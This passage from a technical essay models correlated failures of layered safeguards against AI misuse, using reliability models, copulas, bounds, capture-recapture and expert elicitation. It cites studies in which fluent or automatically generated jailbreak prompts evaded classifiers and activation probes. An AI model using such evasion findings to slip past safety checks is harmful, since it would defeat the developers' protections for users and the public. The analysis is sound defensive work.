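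The beta-factor model is misleading when a shared cause would defeat some of the group but not all of it. Suppose the developer adds a third classifier that misses 5% of ordinary attempts and 60% of novel ones, which is also 10.5% overall. Under the beta factor, the joint miss rate falls only to 0.033, because in that model whatever defeats A and B together also defeats the third classifier. With the common-cause node, it falls to 0.022. The third classifier prevents about 5 of expected harm under the beta factor and 16 with the common-cause node, so if it cost 10 per serious attempt, it would be worth adding only in the second case.

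Two refinements relax the all-or-nothing assumption. The risk handbook of the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, sets out both. The multiple Greek letter model adds a number γ, the probability that a cause shared by two components extends to a third. For three components,

P(all fail) ≈ ((1 − β)Q)³ + 1.5 × (1 − β)Q × β(1 − γ)Q + βγQ.

The terms cover three separate failures, one separate failure plus a shared failure of the other two, and a single cause that disables all three. Setting γ to 1 reduces the model to the beta factor model.

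The alpha-factor model takes its numbers directly from failure records. Each αₖ is the share of failure events in which exactly k components failed, and

P(all fail) ≈ (α₁Q)³ + 1.5 × α₁Q × α₂Q + α₃Q.

Suppose that of 100 recorded failure events, 80 involved one component, 15 involved two and 5 involved all three. With a Q of 0.105, all three components fail with probability 0.008, and about two-thirds of that comes from a single cause disabling all of them. The events that contribute most to the probability of total failure are therefore the rarest in the records, so an analyst has the least data on them.

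The NRC uses the alpha factor in its plant models and still considers the beta factor useful where information about shared failures is scarce. All these models assume that every component in a group is equally reliable, which is nearly true of A and B but not of a classifier and account vetting. The NRC generally doesn't group such different components together, and acknowledges that this understates the risk, since different machines may share maintenance staff and surroundings. At the Sequoyah plant in 1998, the packing failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven feedwater pumps, which had similar parts despite their different drives. A developer who groups the classifiers but leaves out account vetting likewise assumes that vetting fails independently of them.

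Values of β and α also transfer poorly. Some NRC models took values for components within one reactor unit and applied them to similar components in neighbouring units. In a preliminary review of 341 shared failures, only about 10% involved similar components across units. The NRC now advises analysts to multiply the borrowed values by 0.1 until better ones exist. A developer who takes β from tests of two AI judges and applies it to a classifier and a human reviewer could easily make an error of similar size.

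### Correlations and copulas

If the developer has only miss rates and a φ, the formula for φ gives the joint miss rate of a pair exactly. For A and B it becomes

expected loss = 17 + 94φ.

B and C have an expected loss of 35 if they fail independently. A φ of only 0.10 between A and B raises their joint miss rate to 0.020, the same as for B and C. But B and C cost 9 more, so they become the better choice only when φ exceeds 0.19. In the example, φ is 0.29 out of a possible 0.95, and A and B together are worth 1.45 multiplication-equivalent layers, which is below the break-even point of about 1.6.

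This comparison also depends on B and C being independent. Their expected loss is 35 + 120φ, where φ is the value for that pair, so a φ of just 0.075 would raise it to 44, the same as for A and B. If both pairs had the same positive φ, A and B would always have the lower expected loss. The developer therefore needs to know how much more A and B tend to fail together than B and C do, not just that safeguards tend to fail together.

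A copula is a function that combines separate probabilities into a joint one, with a setting for the strength of dependence. That setting is often called a correlation, although it may not be φ. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, show how much this matters. For two events with probabilities of 29% and 22%, a correlation of 0.2 gives a joint probability of 0.101 by the formula for φ, but 0.0695 by the Frank copula, a common alternative. Another common choice, the Gaussian copula, assumes a hidden bell-curve score behind each miss and correlates the scores. Entering 0.29 for A and B gives three different answers:

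| What 0.29 refers to | Joint miss rate | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| φ between the misses | 0.038 | 44 |
| Correlation in a Gaussian copula | 0.023 | 29 |
| Correlation in a Frank copula | 0.013 | 19 |

In the last two rows, A and B would beat B and C only because of a mistake about units. A Gaussian copula needs a correlation of about 0.55 to match a φ of 0.29.

The formula for φ can also produce an invalid joint probability if the value entered for φ is impossible given the miss rates. In the example from Ferson and colleagues, a correlation of −1 gives a joint probability of −0.124. For A and B, φ cannot be lower than about −0.12.

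### Why pairwise correlations are not enough for three

The miss rates and pairwise φ values determine the full joint distribution of misses for two safeguards, but not for three. With the miss rates of A, B and C fixed, a φ of 0.29 between A and B, and a φ of zero between C and each of them, the joint miss rate of all three could still be anything from 0 to 0.020. At the lower end, C catches every attempt that gets past both classifiers. At the upper end, it misses 53% of them.

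The expected loss of the full set could therefore be anywhere from 18 to 38. B and C alone have an expected loss of 35, which falls within that range, so a complete list of pairwise correlations does not show whether adding A is worthwhile. The common-cause node gives 0.0076 for all three because it assumes that C misses a fifth of each type of attempt whatever the classifiers do. A Gaussian copula makes a similar assumption and gives the same figure. To check either assumption, the developer has to count how often C misses the attempts that got past both A and B.

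Alotaibi and Ahmed also used measures that cover all the safeguards at once, because pairwise statistics can hide how the whole set behaves. On one scale, where independent safeguards score 0, their seven safeguards scored 0.31. Without the guard model, which had concealed much of the overlap, the other six scored 0.58. Such a score can reveal overlap, but it can't replace a count of joint misses.

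### Bounds without an assumption about dependence

Miss rates alone still limit the joint miss rate, which is why the figure for A and B has to lie between 0 and 0.10. The lower limit is above zero only when the two miss rates, a and b, add up to more than 1, because the two sets of misses must then overlap. The general form is the Fréchet bounds:

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ joint miss rate ≤ min(a, b).

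Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that no tighter bounds are possible without information about dependence. Ferson and colleagues add a version for cases where an analyst knows only that the dependence is not negative, which raises the lower bound to a × b. For the three pairs, the results are:

| Pair | Joint miss rate | Expected loss | Expected loss if dependence is not negative |
|---|---|---|---|
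| A and B | 0 to 0.10 | 6 to 106 | 17 to 106 |
| B and C | 0 to 0.10 | 15 to 115 | 35 to 115 |
| A and C | 0 to 0.11 | 15 to 125 | 37 to 125 |

The ranges overlap almost completely, so we cannot rank the pairs from the miss rates alone. A more sophisticated calculation would not help, because the same three rates are consistent with A missing everything B misses while C catches all of it, and also with the reverse.

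Bounds also can never prove that adding a weaker safeguard reduces harm, because the upper bound on the joint miss rate is always the lowest individual miss rate. Adding A, C or both to B leaves the upper bound at 0.10. Bounds are more useful as a check on other methods, because a joint miss rate outside them must be a mistake. They can also be enough on their own when one safeguard is very good. If B missed only one attempt in 1,000, expected harm could not exceed 1, whatever the dependence between safeguards.

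Probability bounds analysis extends the method to uncertain inputs. If A's miss rate is between 0.08 and 0.14 and B's is between 0.07 and 0.13, their joint miss rate is between 0 and 0.13. For a quantity such as the damage from an attack, the analyst can draw a probability box, which is a pair of curves that enclose every plausible probability distribution. *An open toolbox for the reduction, inference computation and sensitivity analysis* (Tolo, Patelli and Beer) puts intervals and probability boxes inside a Bayesian network, which makes the calculations much more demanding.

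Ferson and colleagues caution that a range can become too wide when the same unknown enters a calculation twice. For example, expected loss is 6 to 106 with safeguards A and B, and 18 to 118 with C added. Subtracting the first range from the second suggests that adding C could increase expected loss by as much as 112. The increase can't exceed 12, the cost of C, because the full set never lets through an attempt that A and B would have stopped. The developer should instead calculate bounds directly on the difference between two combinations.

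### When the miss rates are themselves uncertain

Safeguards can also become dependent because the developer is unsure of their miss rates. Suppose there are no novel attempts, but there is a 10% chance that the developer's test attacks were far too easy. If the tests were sound, A and B each miss 5% of all attempts. If the tests were too easy, A misses 65% and B misses 55%. Suppose also that A and B miss independently once their true rates are known. The arithmetic is the same as in the example with novel attempts, so the chance that both miss the next attempt is again 0.038.

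The two situations differ greatly over many attempts. If a tenth of attempts are novel, about 38 out of 1,000 get past both classifiers. If the developer is instead unsure about the tests, there is a 90% chance that two or three get through and a 10% chance that about 358 do. Better testing can resolve that doubt, because A would miss either about 5 or about 65 of 100 representative attempts. The developer could then multiply the classifiers' true miss rates to estimate how many attempts get past both. When some attempts are harder than others, the classifiers' misses remain dependent no matter how well the developer knows the overall miss rates.

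Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which is randomness in events, from epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the parameters. The result of the next coin toss is aleatory even if the coin is known to be fair. Whether the coin is fair is epistemic, and many tosses will gradually settle the question.

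Their problem came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could credibly claim that it was free of faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might be. Littlewood and Rushby therefore use the probability that the simple system has any fault at all, instead of its failure rate. If p₁ is the probability that the complex system fails on a given demand and p₂ is the probability that the simple one is faulty, then, with both values known,

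P(both fail) ≤ p₁ × p₂.

Multiplication works here because whether the simple system is faulty does not change from one demand to the next. A failure of the complex system may mean that the demand is difficult, but it is no evidence about whether the simple system is faulty. To be cautious, the calculation assumes that a faulty simple system fails whenever the complex one does.

This result does not help with A and B, because no classifier can plausibly claim to be perfect. For two ordinary systems, Littlewood and Rushby note that the covariance in difficulty remains even when both failure rates are known. Uncertainty about the rates adds a second covariance:

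joint miss rate = product of the expected miss rates + average covariance from difficulty + covariance between the uncertain miss rates.

The last term is positive if bad news about one safeguard is also bad news about the other. Littlewood and Rushby give the example of assessors who see one system fail in testing, wonder whether its developers understood the requirements, and lose confidence in the other system too. A later paper, *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, treats such dependence between an assessor's beliefs as the normal case.

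Few assessors can fully describe their joint beliefs about two unknown rates. Littlewood and Rushby suggest assigning a probability u to some common fault defeating both systems, and otherwise treating beliefs about the two as independent. The bound becomes u + (1 − u) × P₁ × P₂, where P₁ and P₂ are the assessors' average estimates when no such fault exists. They suggest 0.00001 as a cautious value of u for a critical system with very little shared machinery. AI developers have no comparable record to justify a figure that low.

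In the original example, all the safeguards miss independently. The same device can add an invented 1% chance that a common fault defeats every one of them. The expected loss then rises from 17 to 27 for A and B, and from 35 to 45 for B and C, so the gap between the pairs hardly changes. A doubt that affects every combination equally may be a reason not to deploy the model, but it doesn't help in choosing between pairs. Doubt about the classifiers' tests does matter to that choice, because it affects both A and B but only one member of the pair B and C.

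This doubt needs its own node in the network, with arrows to the nodes for a miss by A and a miss by B. Like the node for a model's concealed aims, it has one value for the whole deployment, so evidence from one attempt changes the forecast for all later ones.

### A common-cause node and a new attacker

A common-cause node describes the attackers whose attempts the developer used to fit it. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested each safeguard on 100 harmful requests ending in a machine-generated string. A filter for unlikely text blocked all of them, while a probe of the model's internal activity blocked 22. On Vicuna, neither blocked any of 100 fluent prompts written to evade each safeguard. Together, the two would therefore have blocked all of the first set and none of the second.

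A developer who had seen only the first attack would conclude that the filter never misses. Changing the proportions of the types in T could not correct that error, because T would have no state for fluent prompts. The strength of the common cause also depends on the model. Differences between requests accounted for 69% of the variation in whether attacks succeeded on Vicuna, but 50% on Llama 2.

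Forged credentials could change the example's result in the same way. If C began to miss 80% of the novel attempts instead of 20%, the joint miss rate of B and C would rise from 0.020 to 0.053 and their expected loss from 35 to 68, well above the 44 for A and B. To allow for this, the developer can add a node for the kind of attacker, with arrows to T and to any safeguard whose miss rate depends on the attacker's skills, and fill in separate miss rates for each kind.

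## Estimating the numbers from incomplete evidence

Every way of modelling dependence needs numbers, and developers rarely have all of them. In the example with novel attempts, A and B would do as follows on 10,000 serious attempts:

| | B catches | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catches | 8,280 | 620 | 8,900 |
| A misses | 720 | 380 | 1,100 |
| Total | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Nobody has this table for live traffic. The 380 attempts that got past both classifiers look like ordinary requests because neither classifier flagged them. When A blocks a prompt, the model produces no answer for B to check, so the developer can't tell how B would have handled the 8,900 attempts that A caught. The developer can fill in every cell by running a test, but the attempts then come from its own testers instead of real attackers, and a fallible grader decides which answers were harmful.

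### What the records leave out

Suppose A and B run in sequence, and later investigations reveal all 380 attempts that got through. B's log then shows 380 misses in 1,100 attempts, or 34.5%. A developer who took this for B's overall miss rate would expect B and C together to let through 6.9% of attempts, when the true figure is 2%. The developer can't correct this mistake from the log, because B might have missed anywhere from none to all of the 8,900 attempts that A blocked first. B's overall miss rate could therefore be anywhere from 3.8% to 92.8%.

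The remedy is to let the model answer a random sample of the blocked prompts in a closed system, where nobody receives the answers, and run B on the results. If B missed 35 of 500, or 7%, its overall miss rate would be (380 + 0.07 × 8,900) / 10,000, or about 10%, give or take two percentage points. This doesn't work for safeguards such as account closure, because a replay can't show what the account's owner would have tried next. Human reviewers may judge a case differently if they know that a classifier has already blocked it, so the developer should not tell them.

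Grading errors can also hide joint misses. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the same answer to an AI grader twice for *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the two verdicts on whether it was harmful differed in 4.7% of cases, so they used the majority of five verdicts. One of them also labelled 618 answers without seeing the grader's verdicts, and the grader had flagged only 69% of those the human judged harmful. A grader with that detection rate would report about 26 of every 38 joint misses. The 69% is probably too low for answers in general, because most of the 618 were ones on which the grader had given inconsistent verdicts or none.

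Grading errors are worse when the grader tends to miss the same attempts as a safeguard. If the grader overlooked half of the novel attempts that got past both A and B, the count of joint misses would fall from 380 to about 201. A developer should therefore avoid grading tests with the model it uses as its output classifier.

Cleaning up the labels can itself introduce bias. For one of Yang's collections, a person relabelled 224 actions without seeing the original labels, and the project discarded the 31 actions on which the two labels disagreed. The remaining labels are more trustworthy, but the discarded actions may be the kind that several safeguards misjudge together.

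Test attempts can also be easier to catch than real ones. Yang hid the written descriptions of the 560 dangerous actions from the AI judges because 126 of them contained a word that revealed the threat. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, one probe blocked 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful requests to Vicuna but none of the 100 prompts that an automated attack had written for the same requests. Its miss rate was 11% for the plain requests and 100% for the automated attack, so each test result should go into the table for the kind of attacker it represents.

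### Scoring every safeguard on the same attempts

The best test data come from running every safeguard on the same attempts with blocking switched off. The joint miss rate of any combination is then the share of attempts that all its members miss. This works for safeguards that only pass or block, but if one changes the prompt or the answer, the developer has to test the combination together.

Prompts that an attacker has refined against A will make A look worse than B. Alotaibi and Ahmed avoided this by pooling 100 prompts from each of eight attack searches, one against each of their seven safeguards and one against the unprotected model. They also found that 6.3% of the model's answers changed when they sent it identical prompts again, even though they had set it to choose the most likely word every time.

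The developer should also run the attempts with no safeguards. Vicuna gave harmful answers to 73.5% of the 800 pooled prompts without safeguards and to 71.1% with one of the probes active, so the probe made a difference of only 2.4 percentage points. Without the first measurement, the developer might credit the probe with stopping all 28.9% of attacks that failed. The model's own resistance accounts for the other 26.5 percentage points, and the network should include it as a separate safeguard so that the developer does not credit it to both A and B.

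Comparing results with the run without safeguards also shows which safeguards leave the model's answers unchanged. Such safeguards explained most of the apparent dependence between pairs of safeguards on Alotaibi and Ahmed's pooled prompts.

### Estimating how many attempts both missed

In live use, a developer might run A and B on every request and have people check whatever either one flags. The developer could then count the 9,620 harmful attempts that were caught (8,280 by both, 620 by only A and 720 by only B), but not the ones that got past both.

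Ecologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them and fish again. The share of marked fish in the second catch indicates how much of the population the first one covered. This method is called capture–recapture, and epidemiologists use it with overlapping lists of patients. Here, A caught 92% of the attempts that B caught. If A also caught 92% of those that B missed, the 620 that only A caught would be 92% of that group, leaving 54:

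missed by both ≈ (caught only by A × caught only by B) / caught by both = 620 × 720 / 8,280 = 54.

The true number of attempts that both classifiers miss is 380. Multiplying their true miss rates, 11% for A and 10% for B, gives only 110. The developer's estimate is even lower because it uses the wrong rates. Measured only on attempts that the other classifier caught, A seems to miss 8% and B 7%. The developer would therefore estimate a joint miss rate of about 0.6% and an expected loss of about 12 with A and B, when the true loss is 44.

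The size of the error depends on the odds ratio of the two classifiers' misses, which is 1 if they miss independently. The correct number of attempts missed by both is 54 times this ratio. The ratio is about 7 in the example, but the developer can't calculate it from the three counts, which would be the same whether the number missed by both was 0 or 5,000. The developer could borrow a ratio from elsewhere. The ratio is about 15 in Yang's counts for two AI judges that each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions, which would give about 820 missed attempts. It is about 0.86 in the counts for the fixed rules and one judge, which would give about 46.

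False alarms, by contrast, raise the estimate. If A alone also flagged 1,000 harmless requests and nobody checked them, the formula would give 141 missed attempts instead of 54. Walter's *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited* explains that medical researchers often work with confirmed positives only, because doctors seldom do the confirming test on people whose first results were negative.

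A third safeguard can reveal the dependence if it fails independently of the other two. In the example, C catches 80% of the attempts that A or B caught, and it also catches 304 that both missed. If C caught 80% of the attempts that both missed as well, there were 380 of them, which is correct. But if C caught only 20% of novel attempts, the same calculation would give 118 instead of 380. The developer has replaced an assumption about A and B with one about C, which helps only if the new assumption is easier to defend.

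Reports from victims or the police are another source. They cover only attacks that succeeded, so they give direct evidence about the missing cell, but the developer has to guess what fraction of successful attacks is reported. Thirty-eight reports would mean 380 successful attacks if one in ten is reported, and 76 if half are.

### Why two detectors cannot reveal their own dependence

Checking every flag takes staff, and some developers may have only the two classifiers' verdicts, with no true labels. Medical statisticians call this testing without a gold standard. Each request falls into one of four cells, depending on which classifiers flag it. The four shares add up to 1, so the data provide only three independent numbers. But there are at least five unknowns: the share of requests that are harmful, two miss rates and two false-alarm rates. Dependence between the classifiers adds two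 more, one among harmful requests and one among harmless ones.

| Detectors | Independent numbers in the data | Unknowns if errors are independent | Unknowns with dependence for every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 21 |

When there are more unknowns than numbers to determine them, different answers fit the data equally well, and collecting more data of the same kind does not help tell them apart. Statisticians call such unknowns unidentified.

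Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, found a partial solution. They used two tests on two populations in which the disease is not equally common but each test has the same error rates, which gives six numbers for six unknowns. Their example compared two skin tests for tuberculosis in an American school district and a sanatorium. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases, close to the 3.0% and 3.3% found in a separate study of 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis.

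However, the method assumes that the two tests err independently among people who have the disease, and also among people who don't. Hui and Walter considered this reasonable for tests that work on unrelated principles, such as an X-ray and a blood test. It is less obviously reasonable for two skin tests, and even less so for two classifiers. We also can't tell from the data whether the assumption is false, because six unknowns can usually fit six numbers exactly. If A and B never raised false alarms, the method would fit the data from two populations of requests perfectly and return miss rates of 8% and 7%, the same wrong answers as capture–recapture.

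Adding populations does not solve the problem, because each one provides only another mixture of the same two sets of results, those for harmful requests and those for harmless ones. Hui and Walter could separate the two only by assuming independence within each. The error rates may also differ between populations. *Comparison of Two Bayesian Methods* notes that the accuracy of medical tests changes with outside factors, and attackers using vetted company accounts probably word their requests differently from anonymous attackers.

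There is also a mirror-image solution, in which the harmful and harmless labels are swapped and both detectors perform worse than chance. *A Dirichlet‐Multinomial Gibbs Algorithm for Assessing the Accuracy of Binary Tests* (2026) calls this label switching. It is easy to rule out for any classifier that performs better than chance.

*Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests* (Dendukuri and Joseph, 2001) estimates an infection rate with and without assuming that two tests are independent. Among 162 Cambodian refugees in Canada, a stool examination found the parasite Strongyloides in 40, and a blood test was positive for 125. These results fit an infection rate of 25%, 77% or even 100%, so Dendukuri and Joseph added what specialists in tropical medicine believed about the accuracy of each test. When they assumed independence, their best estimate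 was that 76% of the refugees were infected. Allowing for dependence raised it to 82% or 85%, depending on the model, and assuming the strongest possible dependence raised it to 91% or 95%.

The researchers warn that such prior beliefs keep influencing the results no matter how many patients join the study. Still, they could be fairly sure that at least half of the refugees were infected. A developer can likewise try every plausible strength of dependence and keep only the conclusions that hold for all of them.

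Several kinds of further evidence would identify the dependence between A and B:

- **A random audit.** People label a random sample of all requests, including those that neither classifier flagged. This is the cleanest solution but often impractical. If 380 harmful attempts were hidden among ten million unflagged requests, a sample of 10,000 would most likely contain none.
- **Planted attempts.** Staff send harmful requests through ordinary accounts and count how many get past both classifiers. Every label is known, but the attempts may not resemble those of real attackers.
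- **More detectors.** Dendukuri and Joseph report that classical methods allowing for dependence need at least four tests. Even four are too few to estimate a separate dependence for every pair, so the analyst has to assume a simpler pattern, such as one measure of severity that affects all the tests.

### Updating on joint misses

Planted attempts and other labelled tests show joint misses directly. Suppose the developer has a credence (a degree of belief, expressed as a probability) of 0.10 that A and B share a common cause, which would make their joint miss rate 0.038. It has a credence of 0.90 that they miss independently, at a rate of 0.011. These credences are invented. In 200 labelled tests, both classifiers miss the same attempt five times. By Bayes' rule,

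new odds = old odds × (0.038 / 0.011)⁵ × (0.962 / 0.989)¹⁹⁵ = 0.111 × 2.23 = 0.247,

which is a credence of 0.20. Each joint miss multiplies the odds of a common cause by about 3.5, while each of the other 195 tests lowers them by almost 3%.

Five joint misses might seem to be stronger evidence, since 2.5% is more than twice the rate that independence predicts. But we would expect 2.2 joint misses with independence and 7.6 with a common cause, and five is about halfway between. Other results would have been more informative:

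| Joint misses in 200 tests | Factor by which the odds change | New credence in a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004 | 0.0004 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 100 | 0.92 |

The calculation allows only two joint miss rates, although a rate of 0.025 would fit five joint misses better than either. A developer who is unsure how strong the common cause is should spread probability over several values. With only two, the developer may become very confident in the closer one even though both are wrong.

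The joint miss rate can be above zero even if 200 tests produce no joint misses. If the rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1.5%, the 95% upper limit. The result is strong evidence against a rate of 3.8% but only weak evidence against 1.1%, since independent classifiers would produce no joint misses in about one in nine series of 200 tests. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without a joint miss. Yang had the same difficulty with a collection of 129 dangerous actions, where no pairing of the rules with a judge had a joint miss, so the study could give only bounds for those pairs.

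The limit also assumes that the tests are independent. If the 200 prompts were 20 attack methods, each worded ten ways, and all ten wordings of a method succeeded or failed together, the developer would effectively have 20 tests, and the upper limit would be 14%.

### Asking experts and language models

The initial credence of 0.10 and any unmeasured miss rates usually come from expert judgement. Murray and colleagues use the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first studies the question and answers alone, giving a best estimate and a range. A facilitator then shows the group all the answers without names. The experts discuss the evidence and clear up any misunderstanding of the question, but they do not have to agree. Each then gives a second estimate in private, and the facilitator averages the second estimates.

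The protocol gives every expert equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed an alternative that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The organiser already knows the answers to these questions, and for each one the experts give a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Cooke's method scores each expert on calibration, meaning how well the stated probabilities match the results, and on how narrow the ranges are. It multiplies the two scores to set the expert's weight. With ten questions, an expert whose ranges miss one answer might have a calibration score of 0.68, while one whose ranges miss five might score 0.014 and have almost no influence.

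Cooke's approach is attractive when confident people disagree, as they do in this field, but it needs good test questions. These could come from published measurements, such as the share of dangerous actions that two particular AI judges both missed. Few such measurements exist so far, and the best-informed experts may already know them. Skill at predicting past test results may also not extend to future attackers.

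Few experts can say what a φ of 0.29 means. It is easier to ask them, out of 100 attempts that A missed, how many B would also miss. If A's miss rate is 0.11, an answer of 35 gives a joint miss rate of 0.11 × 0.35, or about 0.038. The facilitator can then check the answer by asking, out of 100 attempts that B missed, how many A would also miss. An expert who said 35 to the first question should say about 38 to the second. If the answer is very different, the expert should reconsider. Averaging experts' answers can produce a figure that none of them believes, such as 35 when one expert says 10 and another says 60.

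Few people are experts on both AI and a specific threat, so Murray and colleagues also explore using language models as estimators, after comparing the models' answers with those of human experts. Rahul and Chowdhury (2026), in *Human-AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support*, used language models to simulate a panel of people, who estimated the 99 unknown probabilities in a network about customers' intention to consult a doctor of traditional Indian medicine. The researchers dropped extreme answers and averaged the rest.

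Rahul and Chowdhury present this as a quick first draft that does not replace real data. In a later step, they generate artificial data from the completed network and use them to refine the tables. This could give a false impression, because the artificial data contain only what the language models put in, so they can make the numbers more consistent but not more accurate.

A large panel of simulated experts may also be no more informative than a few real ones. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.5, averaging 20 of them is only as good as averaging about two independent experts. The problem is worse for safeguards, because a developer might ask a language model how often classifiers built from similar models fail together, and its estimate would miss any weakness that it shares with the classifiers. Rahul and Chowdhury also cite a warning that language models may have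 memorised well-known networks, which would make them look better at building networks than they are.

### Evidence that shares an assumption

Pieces of evidence can depend on each other, just as safeguards can. If the developer counts two reports as new evidence when each draws on the 200 tests, its credence in a common cause will rise to 0.36 instead of 0.20. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call this mistake correlation neglect. In their mathematical model, a person who neglects correlation can make worse decisions after receiving useful advice from an AI system, because the advice repeats what the person already knew.

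The 200 tests also support an estimate only if they resemble real attempts, the grader is reliable, and the developer deploys the same model version that it tested. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes a simple bound, under which the doubt about a conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts about the claims it needs, however those doubts are related. If the doubts about these three assumptions were 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, the doubt about the conclusion would be at most 0.20. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the bound for general use, because over a long argument it leaves almost no confidence in any conclusion, but it is still useful for a list this short. Independent doubts would give 0.19, so dependence hardly matters here, though it matters much more when one piece of evidence is supposed to compensate for weaknesses in another.

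*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) studied that situation with a small Bayesian network. The claim was that a safety system would fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000. One leg of the argument was a long series of tests without a failure, and the other was a formal check that the program met its specification. The tests could mislead if the oracle, the means of judging whether each output was correct, was faulty, and the formal check could mislead if the specification was wrong.

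With one set of invented beliefs about the system, testing alone and the formal check alone each left a doubt of 0.12. Using both left 0.045, which is more than the 0.014 obtained by multiplying the two doubts. With another set, in which a wrong specification made a faulty oracle more likely, testing alone left a doubt of 0.074, and adding the formal check reduced it only to 0.062. When the two faults almost always occurred together, a successful formal check could even increase the doubt slightly.

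Good test results can also reduce confidence. In one of Littlewood and Wright's cases, an imagined expert was 99.6% confident in the claim before testing and only 66.8% confident after 17,921 tests without a failure. The expert had thought that even a system that satisfied the claim would probably fail about seven times in that many tests. A perfect record therefore suggested that the oracle was missing failures, and the expert's probability that it was faulty rose from 0.6% to 47%. The expert also believed that a faulty oracle usually went with a wrong specification, in which case the system would be far less reliable.

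Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether real experts hold such beliefs. To be cautious, they also assume that a faulty oracle never reports a failure, which is too pessimistic for most AI graders. But a similar result can easily arise with A and B. In the calculation with two possibilities, zero joint misses in 200 tests cut the credence in a common cause from 0.10 to 0.0004. Suppose that 0.02 of the original 0.10 belongs to a third possibility, that A and B share a common cause but the tests contain no novel attempts. Under that possibility, the joint miss rate in the tests would be only 0.0025, so zero joint misses would be likely. After that result, the credence in a common cause would be 0.11, slightly higher than before the tests.

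The developer can check for this by counting each classifier's misses separately. In 200 representative tests, A should miss about 22 attempts and B about 20. If each misses only about ten, the tests probably contain no novel attempts.

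## Computing and ranking the combinations

Once the network has its numbers, the developer can compute the expected loss of every combination and choose the lowest. In the example, the choice depends on whether the network includes novel attempts as a common cause:

| Combination | Cost | Expected loss if misses are independent | Expected loss with the common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
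| A | 3 | 113 | 113 |
| B | 3 | 103 | 103 |
| C | 12 | 212 | 212 |
| A and B | 6 | 17 | 44 |
| B and C | 15 | 35 | 35 |
| A and C | 15 | 37 | 37 |
| A, B and C | 18 | 20.2 | 25.6 |

If the safeguards miss independently, adding account vetting (C) to the two classifiers reduces expected harm by only 8.8, less than its cost of 12. With the common cause, more attempts get past both classifiers and C reduces expected harm by 30.4, so the full set is best. A developer who wrongly assumed independence would leave C out and expect a loss of 17, but the true expected loss would be 44.

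### Why a ranked list can miss the best combination

A simpler approach is to rank the safeguards and buy them in order until the budget is spent. Safety engineers often do this with risk importance measures, which indicate how much each component contributes to the system's total risk. One of these, risk reduction worth, divides the system's present risk by the risk it would have if the component never failed.

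Suppose the developer can spend at most 15 per serious attempt. The safeguards rank B, A, C by expected loss when used alone. Following that order, the developer buys B and A for 6 and cannot afford C. With the common cause, this leaves an expected harm of 38, whereas B and C together would have used the whole budget and left 20. The ranking doesn't reflect how well A and C each work alongside B.

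*Selection of risk reduction portfolios under interval-valued probabilities* (Toppila and Salo, 2016) describes a system made of several groups of components. The system works if every group has at least one working component. Each component works half the time, or always if improved. All the components are equally important, so ranking them gives no reason to improve one over another. With two groups of two, the system works 56% of the time. Improving both components in one group raises this to 75%, while improving one in each group raises it to 100%.

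Ranking components also doesn't determine which measures to take. Mancuso, Compare and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian approach for safety barrier portfolio optimization*, used risk reduction worth to rank the components of a nuclear plant's airlock. The riskiest component was a valve that could be improved in two ways, and the ranking did not show which to use. The second was a tank, and the only measure available for it was very expensive. Several cheap measures on other components might have reduced the risk more.

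Rankings can also work fairly well. In *Optimal Risk Reduction Portfolios in Fault Tree Analysis*, Losoi (2013) computed the best set of components to reinforce at each budget for a reactor's heat-removal system. The best order roughly matched the order given by a standard importance measure, but Losoi could establish this only by computing the best sets as well.

### Portfolio decision analysis

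Portfolio decision analysis compares whole sets of actions that compete for the same resources. Alessandro Mancuso, Michele Compare, Ahti Salo and Enrico Zio combined it with Bayesian networks to choose industrial safety measures. *Portfolio optimization of safety measures for reducing risks in nuclear systems* (2017) uses static networks, and *Portfolio optimization of safety measures for the prevention of time-dependent accident scenarios* (2019) extends the method to time-stepped networks.

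Each measure has a binary variable z, which is 1 if the measure is in the combination and 0 if it is not. In the example, (1, 1, 0) means A and B without C. These variables change the probability tables. If a measure lowers the probability of a failure from P to P′, the table entry becomes

P′ × z + P × (1 − z).

For ordinary attempts, the entry is 0.05 (P′) with A and 1 (P) without it, because A stops no attempts when it is not running.

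If several measures act on the same component, the method treats them as alternatives and lists any combination of them as a separate option. In the airlock example, a calibration test divides the valve's failure probability by 10 and a sensor divides it by 100. Mancuso and colleagues entered the two together as a third option that divides it by 10,000, ten times the reduction that multiplying their separate effects would give. The joint option costs 60, while the separate costs add up to 70. A developer could similarly enter A and B together as an option with a measured joint miss rate of 0.038. The developer would not need to explain why they fail together, but the number of possible options doubles with each extra safeguard.

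The developer can then rule out some combinations with constraints:

- **Budget.** The total cost of the chosen measures must not exceed a limit.
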